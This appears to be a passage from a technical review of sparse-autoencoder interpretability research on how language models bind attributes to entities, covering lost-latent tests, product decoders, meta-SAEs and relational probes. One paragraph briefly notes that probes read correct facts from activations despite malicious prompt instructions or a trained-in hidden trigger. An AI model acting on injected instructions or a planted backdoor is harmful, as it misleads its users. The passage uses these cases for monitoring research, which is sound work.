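$$R = \frac{|F(\text{shovel}) \setminus F(\text{yellow shovel})|}{|F(\text{shovel})|}$$

where the numerator counts the latents that are active on the plain noun but not on the same noun after "yellow". In a factored dictionary the rate would be close to zero.

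The rate was mostly between 20 and 60 percent. It was lower in early layers, and with one adjective it levelled off at around 50 percent in the deeper ones. Adding four more adjectives raised it by roughly another 20 points, but the first adjective caused the largest single loss. The pattern was broadly similar in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

Bolik and colleagues also checked that an SAE can pass such a test. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding up known feature directions, with each feature present independently 20 percent of the time. They then compared the latents active on a pair of features with those active on each feature alone. When the SAE was wide enough, the two sets mostly agreed, with overlap scores between 0.8 and 1. The losses on real phrases are therefore not inevitable for SAEs, although the artificial features were independent, unlike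 the properties of words in real text.

Next, they applied the same SAE to activations from earlier layers to look for the lost latents. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. The share was about 40 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 80 percent in Mistral 7B. The model may have used the information before it disappeared from that position. This interpretation assumes that a direction means the same thing in different layers, which becomes less certain as the layers get further apart.

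A latent can be inactive for different reasons, which the encoder's output before the cut-off helps to distinguish. A value near zero means the activation has little component along the latent's encoder direction, and a strongly negative value means the activation points the opposite way. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were negative. Llama 3.1 8B was similar. In Mistral 7B nearly all were negative, and in GPT-2 Small few were in either group. Given these differences between models, the losses probably don't have a single mechanism.

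Bolik and colleagues tested for interference by adding random combinations of latent directions to the noun's activation and counting how many of the noun's latents switched off. In the Gemma models, positive combinations could cause losses as large as the real ones, but mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses grew with depth. In the other three models, every kind of combination caused heavy losses, although the real losses were no larger than in Gemma. Interference may contribute to the real losses, but it doesn't explain how they vary across layers and models.

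Some of the losses may be correct. The word before "shovel" is "a" in "This is a shovel" but "yellow" in "This is a yellow shovel". A latent for "noun directly after an article" should therefore switch off in the second sentence, and so should a copy of a feature that describes the previous word, like the echo features of Wattenberg and Viégas. This would fit the finding that the first adjective causes the most losses. Comparing "a yellow shovel" with "a green shovel" would be a useful control, because the noun follows a colour in both.

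The test also has only one object in each sentence. It shows that the latents for a noun depend on its description, but there is no second object whose colour the model could confuse with the first object's. A sentence with both a yellow shovel and a blue bucket would be a better test of binding.

### Fixed budgets and changes of wording

Bolik and colleagues point out that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents cannot pass their test. Suppose an SAE always has 32 active latents, and adding "yellow" activates four new ones on the noun. Four of the original latents must then switch off, a loss of 12.5 percent, even if the activation still contains everything it did before. This effect alone would cause a loss of 50 percent only if the adjective activated 16 new latents.

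This argument applies to the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which keep the $k$ largest activations. It doesn't account for the results in Gemma, whose SAEs use a threshold for each latent, so the number of active latents can vary. There is also an exception among SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that in their version a latent must be positive as well as among the top $k$. If some of the top $k$ values are negative, fewer than $k$ latents are active and there is room for more.

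The same study measured how often latents stay active when only the wording changes, a comparison that the adjective test lacks. It trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and checked whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Latents active on at least half of the activations almost always did. Rare latents, active on between 0.5 and 5 percent, stayed active 65 percent of the time in the smallest SAE and 58.5 percent in the largest.

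The number of active latents, $k$, was the main cause of these losses. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, while widening the dictionary fourfold made little difference. With a larger $k$, more latents are close enough to the cut-off that a small change can push them below it. In the largest SAE, the latents nearest the cut-off disappeared 94 percent of the time, and those furthest from it less than 1 percent of the time.

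These figures come from a different model and measure, so we can't subtract them from the lost-latent rates. But they suggest that part of the loss after "yellow" could come from weak latents that almost any rewording would switch off. The lost-latent rate counts weakly and strongly active latents equally. Weighting each latent by its activation value and repeating the test with paraphrases of "This is a shovel" would show how much of the loss is specific to the adjective.

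### Combinations that the training data left out

Temporary conjunctions are mostly new, so a useful dictionary must also work on combinations absent from its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this with artificial activations, each a sum of a few known feature directions with random strengths. The first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the feature list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. This is like training an SAE on red triangles, red circles and blue squares, then testing it on a red square.

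An SAE can fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. To separate these failures, the researchers compared the SAE's encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. They ran this search with the true dictionary, the SAE's dictionary, and a dictionary learned by alternating between finding codes and updating directions. Their main measure matches each latent to a true feature and averages the correlations, so 1 is perfect recovery.

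With the true dictionary, the search recovered the features well at every size the researchers tested, up to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on its codes was about 97 percent accurate on the withheld combinations, so the activations contained enough information. The SAEs scored only about 0.15 to 0.4, and replacing the encoder with the search while keeping the SAE's dictionary made little difference. The dictionary from the alternating method scored between 0.75 and 0.95 when there were few enough features. The researchers conclude that the main problem is the learned dictionary, not the encoder.

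The SAEs' directions support this. With 5,000 features, their cosine similarity to the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. No encoder can do well with such a dictionary. The alternating method did no better at that size, with a similarity of about 0.25.

TopK SAEs are an exception when there are few features. With 100 features, they learned a good dictionary, whose directions had a similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. The search scored about 0.87 on withheld combinations when it used this dictionary. Their encoder was weaker, and only about half of the latents it activated were the right ones. An appendix reports that replacing the encoder improved results more generally, especially on the withheld combinations. The encoder therefore matters too, though it cannot make up for a bad dictionary.

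The small amount of training data limits what the large-scale results can show. The SAEs learned from 5,000 activations with ten features active in each, so with 5,000 features, each feature occurred only about ten times. Bolik and colleagues trained their artificial SAEs on at least 15 million activations. Tests with 100 features used up to 100,000 activations, and the SAEs improved only slightly or got worse, but that is still little data for SAE training. The SAEs also recovered familiar combinations poorly, so much of the failure is not specific to new combinations.

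Tests on real language models gave much smaller differences. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers trained on the codes from the alternating method averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. None of these tasks tests combinations of concepts that were held out of training. The researchers note that no public natural-language benchmark does, so it remains untested whether SAEs trained on real models fail on new combinations in the same way.

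## What a faithful dictionary should contain

Whether a composite latent is an error depends on what "faithful" means. A dictionary could count as faithful if it reconstructs activations accurately, if its latents match the variables the model uses, or if it still works on combinations absent from its training data. The same dictionary can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### One example, three standards

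Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding perpendicular vectors of length 1, one each for red, blue, triangle and square. On red triangles it also adds another perpendicular vector, of length 0.2, which later layers read as "warning sign". The SAE's training data contains red triangles, blue triangles and red squares, but no blue squares.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction of the training data | Variables the model uses | A new blue square |
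|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents for colours and shapes | Loses 2 percent of a red triangle's squared length | No latent for the warning | Exact |
| Three latents for the combinations in the data | Exact | No separate latents for colours or shapes | Recovers half of the squared length |
| Four latents for colours and shapes, one for the warning | Exact | All present | Exact |

The missing 2 percent hardly affects the reconstruction score, but later layers rely on it alone to recognise the warning. The dictionary of combinations has a perfect reconstruction score but fails on the first blue square it is given. Only the last dictionary meets all three standards, and SAE training may not find it, because it needs three active latents to represent a red triangle, while the dictionary of combinations needs only one.

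### Parts only

In one view, a dictionary should contain only parts, and a combination should appear as several latents active together. Such a dictionary is small and can describe new combinations. It can also record some pairings if the parts include tags or roles. Wattenberg and Viégas show that, with random orthogonal role matrices, the inner product of the activation with a feature's direction for one role approximates the feature's strength in that role. The dictionary then needs no latents for pairs.

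*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the case for a dictionary of parts with an example. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until they have to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk would have been simpler.

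The problem with this view is that the parts may not identify the whole. "Scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" fit Max Planck as well as Albert Einstein, so a model that knows different facts about the two men must represent something beyond these parts. A defender could add a latent for Einstein and call it a part, but then a part is any direction that isn't a sum of other directions, and we need a way to test for that.

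### Parts and the conjunctions that the model uses

On a more permissive view, the dictionary should also include a latent for a conjunction if the conjunction's vector has an interaction part and later layers use that part. The warning vector qualifies, but a "red triangle" latent that is only the sum of the red and triangle vectors doesn't, because it has no interaction part. An XOR direction like the ones Marks found qualifies only if later layers turn out to use it.

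This view works poorly for models that form conjunctions by a rule. If a model multiplies the vectors for names and cities, every pair has an interaction part that the model can use, and a complete dictionary would need a latent for every pair. The multiplication rule would describe these conjunctions much better than a list of latents.

It is also hard to show that a model never uses a piece of information. In *Slot Machines*, the model used the previous character's trait to detect conflicts but not for simple recall, so an experimenter who tested only recall would have wrongly left that information out of the dictionary.

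### Binding as a relation between tokens

A third view is that no list of latents for single tokens can be enough, because a binding is a relation between tokens. Binding identifiers are good evidence for this view. In "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.", an ideal dictionary would have the latents "Paris" and "first pair" active at the token "Paris". Swapping the two sentences changes the latents there to "Paris" and "second pair", although Alice still lives in Paris. Swapping only the names in the original text leaves the latents there unchanged, although Bob now lives in Paris. The latents at that token therefore don't determine who lives in Paris.

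A match between the tags at two tokens determines which attribute the model binds to which entity. This is why Feng and Steinhardt could restore the original answers by swapping the tags on both the names and the countries.

However, models don't rely only on tags. Sometimes a single activation contains the pairing, so a dictionary could show it. In longer lists, the attribute's token also holds its partner's name, and in the multiple-choice task, the option's token holds its letter. An image model's summary vector also contains the pairing, since there are no other tokens to compare it with.

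The relational view is also compatible with the other two. An SAE's dictionary need not contain the comparisons between tokens, just as a dictionary of words doesn't contain a language's grammar. But the dictionary is then only part of the explanation. For tags, the best account seems to be a list of latents plus a description of how the model matches them.

### Four tests for a proposed conjunction

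An experimenter can choose between a parts-only dictionary and one with conjunctions case by case. Let $r(a,b)$ be the average activation at a chosen token and layer when the parts are $a$ and $b$. The experimenter first measures $w(a,b)$, the remainder after the additive fit used for the two coloured scenes. Even a perfectly additive code leaves some remainder in a finite sample, because the averages are noisy. To correct for this, the experimenter can split the texts into two halves, calculate $w$ in each, and take the inner product. Noise that is independent between the halves cancels on average, leaving only the real interaction. The size of the remainder is not enough to decide whether to include conjunctions, because even a small remainder can matter, as it did in CLIP.

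Next, the experimenter can hold out some pairings and predict them from the rest. With two colours and two shapes, the additive prediction $\hat r$ for a held-out blue square is wrong by exactly $D$, the difference between the two coloured scenes. If the additive prediction fails, a rule with a product may succeed:

$$\hat r(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + p(a) \odot q(b)$$

Uselis and colleagues fitted additive and product rules to scenes with two objects. In the networks they trained from scratch, the additive rule predicted which properties were present in new scenes but not which objects. Adding a product of property vectors let it predict the objects too, and the best version multiplied the vectors for all four properties in the scene. On CLIP, object recognition stayed near zero even with the product. If neither rule predicts a model's objects, the model may have memorised each combination separately,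 or it may follow a rule that the experimenter hasn't tried.

The third test exchanges parts or tags and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. Uselis and colleagues edited CLIP's vectors for images of simple shapes by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. The edited vector matched the intended scene at least 97 percent of the time, even when the object vectors came from images of single objects. Exchanging only the colour is a stricter test of additivity, because exchanging whole objects preserves any interaction between an object's colour and its shape.

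Finally, the experimenter subtracts only $w(a,b)$ and checks whether later layers behave differently. Subtracting a random vector of the same length, or the remainder of another combination, helps control for general damage.

This table applies these tests to a stored pair and a temporary pair, using illustrative numbers. The stored pair is "Michael Jordan", measured at the token "Jordan" and compared with other common first names and surnames. Neither name alone identifies the basketball player. The temporary pair is Alice with Paris, measured at the token "Paris" in texts that put random people in random cities.

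| Test | "Michael Jordan" | Alice with Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Additive fit | Leaves 15 percent of the squared length | Leaves 0.5 percent |
| Held-out pair | The model treats the predicted vector as an unknown person | The model answers "Paris" from the predicted vector |
| Exchange | With "Kevin" in place of the "Michael" part, "basketball" still has a probability of 70 percent | With the tags of Paris and London exchanged, the model says that Alice lives in London |
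| Removal of the remainder | "Basketball" falls from 90 to 20 percent | "Paris" stays at 95 percent |

Results like these would justify a latent for Michael Jordan, but not one for "Alice in Paris". Two of the rows correspond to real experiments on temporary pairs. Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps are exchange tests, and *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports a nearly perfect additive fit in a small model.

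The tests can also give conflicting results. If the remainder is large but removing it doesn't change the tested answers, a latent for the conjunction describes the activation accurately but doesn't help explain those answers.

### Adding products to the decoder

An ordinary SAE can represent an interaction part only by giving it a latent. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead let the decoder multiply latents together. The encoder stays the same, and the reconstruction becomes

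$$\hat x = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

where $z$ contains the latents' activation values, $z \otimes z$ contains all products of two values, and the last term uses products of three. Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have its own learned vector. PolySAE therefore compresses $z$ into a few numbers $p_s = \sum_i U_{is} z_i$, typically 64 of them, squares each one and multiplies it by a learned vector $c_s$. Expanding the squares shows where the interactions come from:

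$$\sum_s c_s\, p_s^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \Big(\sum_s U_{is} U_{js}\, c_s\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the interaction vector for latents $i$ and $j$. Every pair has one, but they all lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. This limit assumes that interactions follow shared patterns, and it keeps the increase in parameters to about 3 percent for GPT-2 Small.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three types of SAE. They chose the best single latent for each of six text classification tasks and measured its F1 score. The average score was about 8 points higher for PolySAEs, though the gain varied from 12 points for some GPT-2 SAEs to less than 1 for one of the Gemma SAEs. The tasks involved classifying texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment, so they don't test binding.

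The decoder with products had lower reconstruction error in only three of the twelve comparisons and higher error in seven. If interactions made up a large share of these activations, we would expect it to reduce the error more consistently.

In one example, the latents for "star" and "coffee" interact on the word "Starbucks". To see whether such interactions are common, Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model to rate 70,000 pairs of latents with non-negligible interaction strength, and 12 percent scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. They also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the strength of an interaction and how often the two latents are active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because covariance is calculated from the latents' joint activity and so should correlate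 with co-occurrence, whereas even random interaction weights would have a correlation near zero.

The steering experiments don't test the products either. Koromilas and colleagues added the individual directions of two latents to GPT-2's activations, without the interaction term. With PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE did better than the ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such concepts. This is evidence that PolySAE learned better directions for the parts. Adding the interaction vector would test the products more directly.

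Products in the decoder also cannot recover a pairing that the encoder has lost. If the two coloured scenes give the same latent values, every product of those values is also the same, and no decoder can distinguish the scenes. PolySAE therefore suits a stored combination such as Starbucks better than several temporary pairings in one vector.

### Training parts and interactions together

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, uses a similar product but trains it with the SAE to correct the reconstruction. The method distinguishes "identity", meaning which features are present, from "integration", meaning how they combine. If $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $v_i$ is a learned vector of 300 numbers, the product term is based on

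$$q = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i f_i v_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (f_i v_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\,(v_i \odot v_j)$$

where the squares apply to each entry separately. Subtracting the second sum removes the square of each single latent and leaves only products of different latents. The correction also includes a linear term, which is another weighted sum of the latents.

On the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, the joint model reduced the reconstruction error by about 41 percent, from 0.275 to 0.162. Most of the benefit came from the linear term. Claflin also measured how much the reconstructions distorted the language model's predictions. The linear term alone reduced this distortion by 50.9 percent, the product term alone by 8.6 percent, and both together by 51.9 percent, so adding products to the linear term gained only one percentage point. If both terms receive the same latents, an ordinary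 decoder could absorb the linear term, so the linear term's benefit is not evidence of interactions.

An earlier version, trained in stages, provides more specific evidence. Claflin used texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral, a two-by-two design like the one that defines $D$. Changing one integration feature affected the model's word choices in a way that adding the separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain (p = 0.027). But this feature was the most sensitive of 7,500, and the interaction concerns the tone of a text, not which attribute belongs to which entity. Integration features were also hard to interpret. In the texts that activated them most strongly, the highlighted tokens tended to be words such as "that" or closing brackets.

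### Splitting latents into parts

A composite latent may still be useful if we can find out what it consists of. The second SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on the decoder directions of a first, which they call a meta-SAE, does this by approximating each direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few "meta-latents":

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\, e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$ and most of the $g_{ij}$ are zero. The first SAE had 49,152 latents for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304, with about four active for each direction. To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent they came from out of five. It was right 73 percent of the time, where chance is 20 percent.

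Some of the parts relate to a word's spelling rather than its meaning. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland, and words starting with "R", and the one for Einstein included words starting with a capital "E".

A meta-SAE approximates each latent's direction as a sum of meta-latents, and it explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions. The other 45 percent might include an interaction term specific to Einstein, but it might also reflect parts missing from the small dictionary or the limit of about four meta-latents. We could test whether this remainder matters by removing it from the model's activations and asking the model questions about Einstein. Without such a test, a good decomposition shows what a composite resembles, but not that the model treats it as a sum.

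### Atoms and molecules

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete set of features. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that each activation is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of "atomic" features and at most $K$ entries of $z(x)$ are non-zero. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation with a smaller maximum number of active latents. Any dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

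The theorem requires that every set of $K$ atoms occur together and that their strengths vary freely. If the strengths of "red" and "triangle" vary independently, one composite direction cannot describe every red triangle, because it fixes the ratio between the two strengths. But if both strengths are always 1, all red triangles lie in the same direction, and the theorem doesn't rule out a composite latent.

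The theory also considers only dictionaries in which no combination of up to $2k$ latents comes close to cancelling out, where $k$ is the number that can be active at once. For an additive code whose parts have equal lengths and are perpendicular, the four composite directions satisfy

$$d_{\text{red triangle}} + d_{\text{blue square}} - d_{\text{blue triangle}} - d_{\text{red square}} = 0$$

so a dictionary that allows two or more active latents cannot contain all four. This is the difference $D$ again. The condition excludes a full set of purely additive composites, but it can allow composites that have an interaction part.

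Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for every atom can still recover the most common ones, as long as each atom sometimes occurs without each of the others. SAEs may also learn "molecules", directions that mix atoms that often occur together, and these should split into atoms as the SAE grows. They tested these ideas on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. In one series of SAEs, a latent for the prefix "a" was replaced at intermediate sizes by latents for "ab", "ap" and similar prefixes, then returned at the largest size.

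The latent no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents in the smaller SAEs from 32 to 128. This may partly explain their disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents while the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. Some composites might therefore result from too few active latents rather than too large a dictionary. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two studies used different kinds of model.

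The theory is less informative about binding. A latent for the interaction between red and triangle could never be active without the latents for both red and triangle, which breaks the rule that atoms must sometimes occur apart. Peng and colleagues extend their result to hierarchies in which a specific feature implies one general feature, but this interaction implies two.

The features in their own example also don't specify who won. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", they list features such as tennis, Djokovic, Nadal and a decisive victory. The same features fit a headline in which Nadal wins. An atom for "Djokovic won" would distinguish the two headlines, but the theory doesn't predict whether a model has one.

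### Reading pairings without a dictionary

If a binding is a relation between tokens, we can read the tokens separately and then compare them. The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues do this, turning "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." into the statements LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

The method first applies a "domain probe" for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods). The probe has a direction $u_i$ for every possible value, equal to the average activation for that value minus the average over all values in the category. At a token with activation $Z$, the probe selects the value with the largest $u_i \cdot Z$, or none if all the scores are below a threshold. The method then pairs each country, occupation or food it has found with the name that has the highest similarity score, which is based on the binding subspace.

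Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates about two people and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored each list of statements the probes produced by dividing the number of statements it shared with the correct list by the number that appear in either list. The probes scored within 10 percent of the model when it was asked directly. They were more accurate than the model's answers in three settings where those answers were unreliable: malicious instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger added in training, and gender stereotypes. The activations can therefore contain the right pairing even when the model's answer is wrong.

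The probes can find only values on their lists, and they assign each value a relation based on its category. Every country is assigned "lives in", so the probes could not distinguish where Alice lives from where she was born. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* also suggests using its grid to monitor pairings. The grid's second number represents the relation, so it might help with such cases.

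The multi-slot probes in *Slot Machines* instead measure how much one token holds about several characters. Each prompt gives 32 activations, one per sentence, and pairing each activation with the trait of each character described so far produces 144 training examples. Bogdan and Lindsey chose four slots because accuracy stopped improving beyond that.

| Method | What it needs besides activations | What it can show about a pairing |
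|---|---|---|
| SAE | No labels for training, but someone must interpret the latents | Latents active together at one token |
| PolySAE or integration features | The same as an SAE | Interactions between latents at one token |
| Meta-SAE | A trained SAE | The parts of a composite latent |
| Propositional probes | Lists of names and attributes, texts with known facts, and questions with known answers | Which attribute belongs to which name, across tokens |
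| Multi-slot probes | A list of traits, and each character's trait and place in the text | The traits of several characters at one token |

Propositional probes can be trained without labels showing which tokens represent each fact. Feng and colleagues knew only which facts each training text contained, so they used the model's gradients to find the most informative token positions.

SAE latents could perhaps replace the domain probes, with the binding subspace still used to match the tokens. This would avoid fixed lists of names and attributes, though the matching step would still need questions with known answers. The dictionary would also need to represent a country with the same latent in the first pair and the second, or someone would first have to recognise which latents stand for the same country. Separate latents for "Thailand, in the first pair" and "Thailand, in the second pair"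 could still work once both were identified as Thailand.
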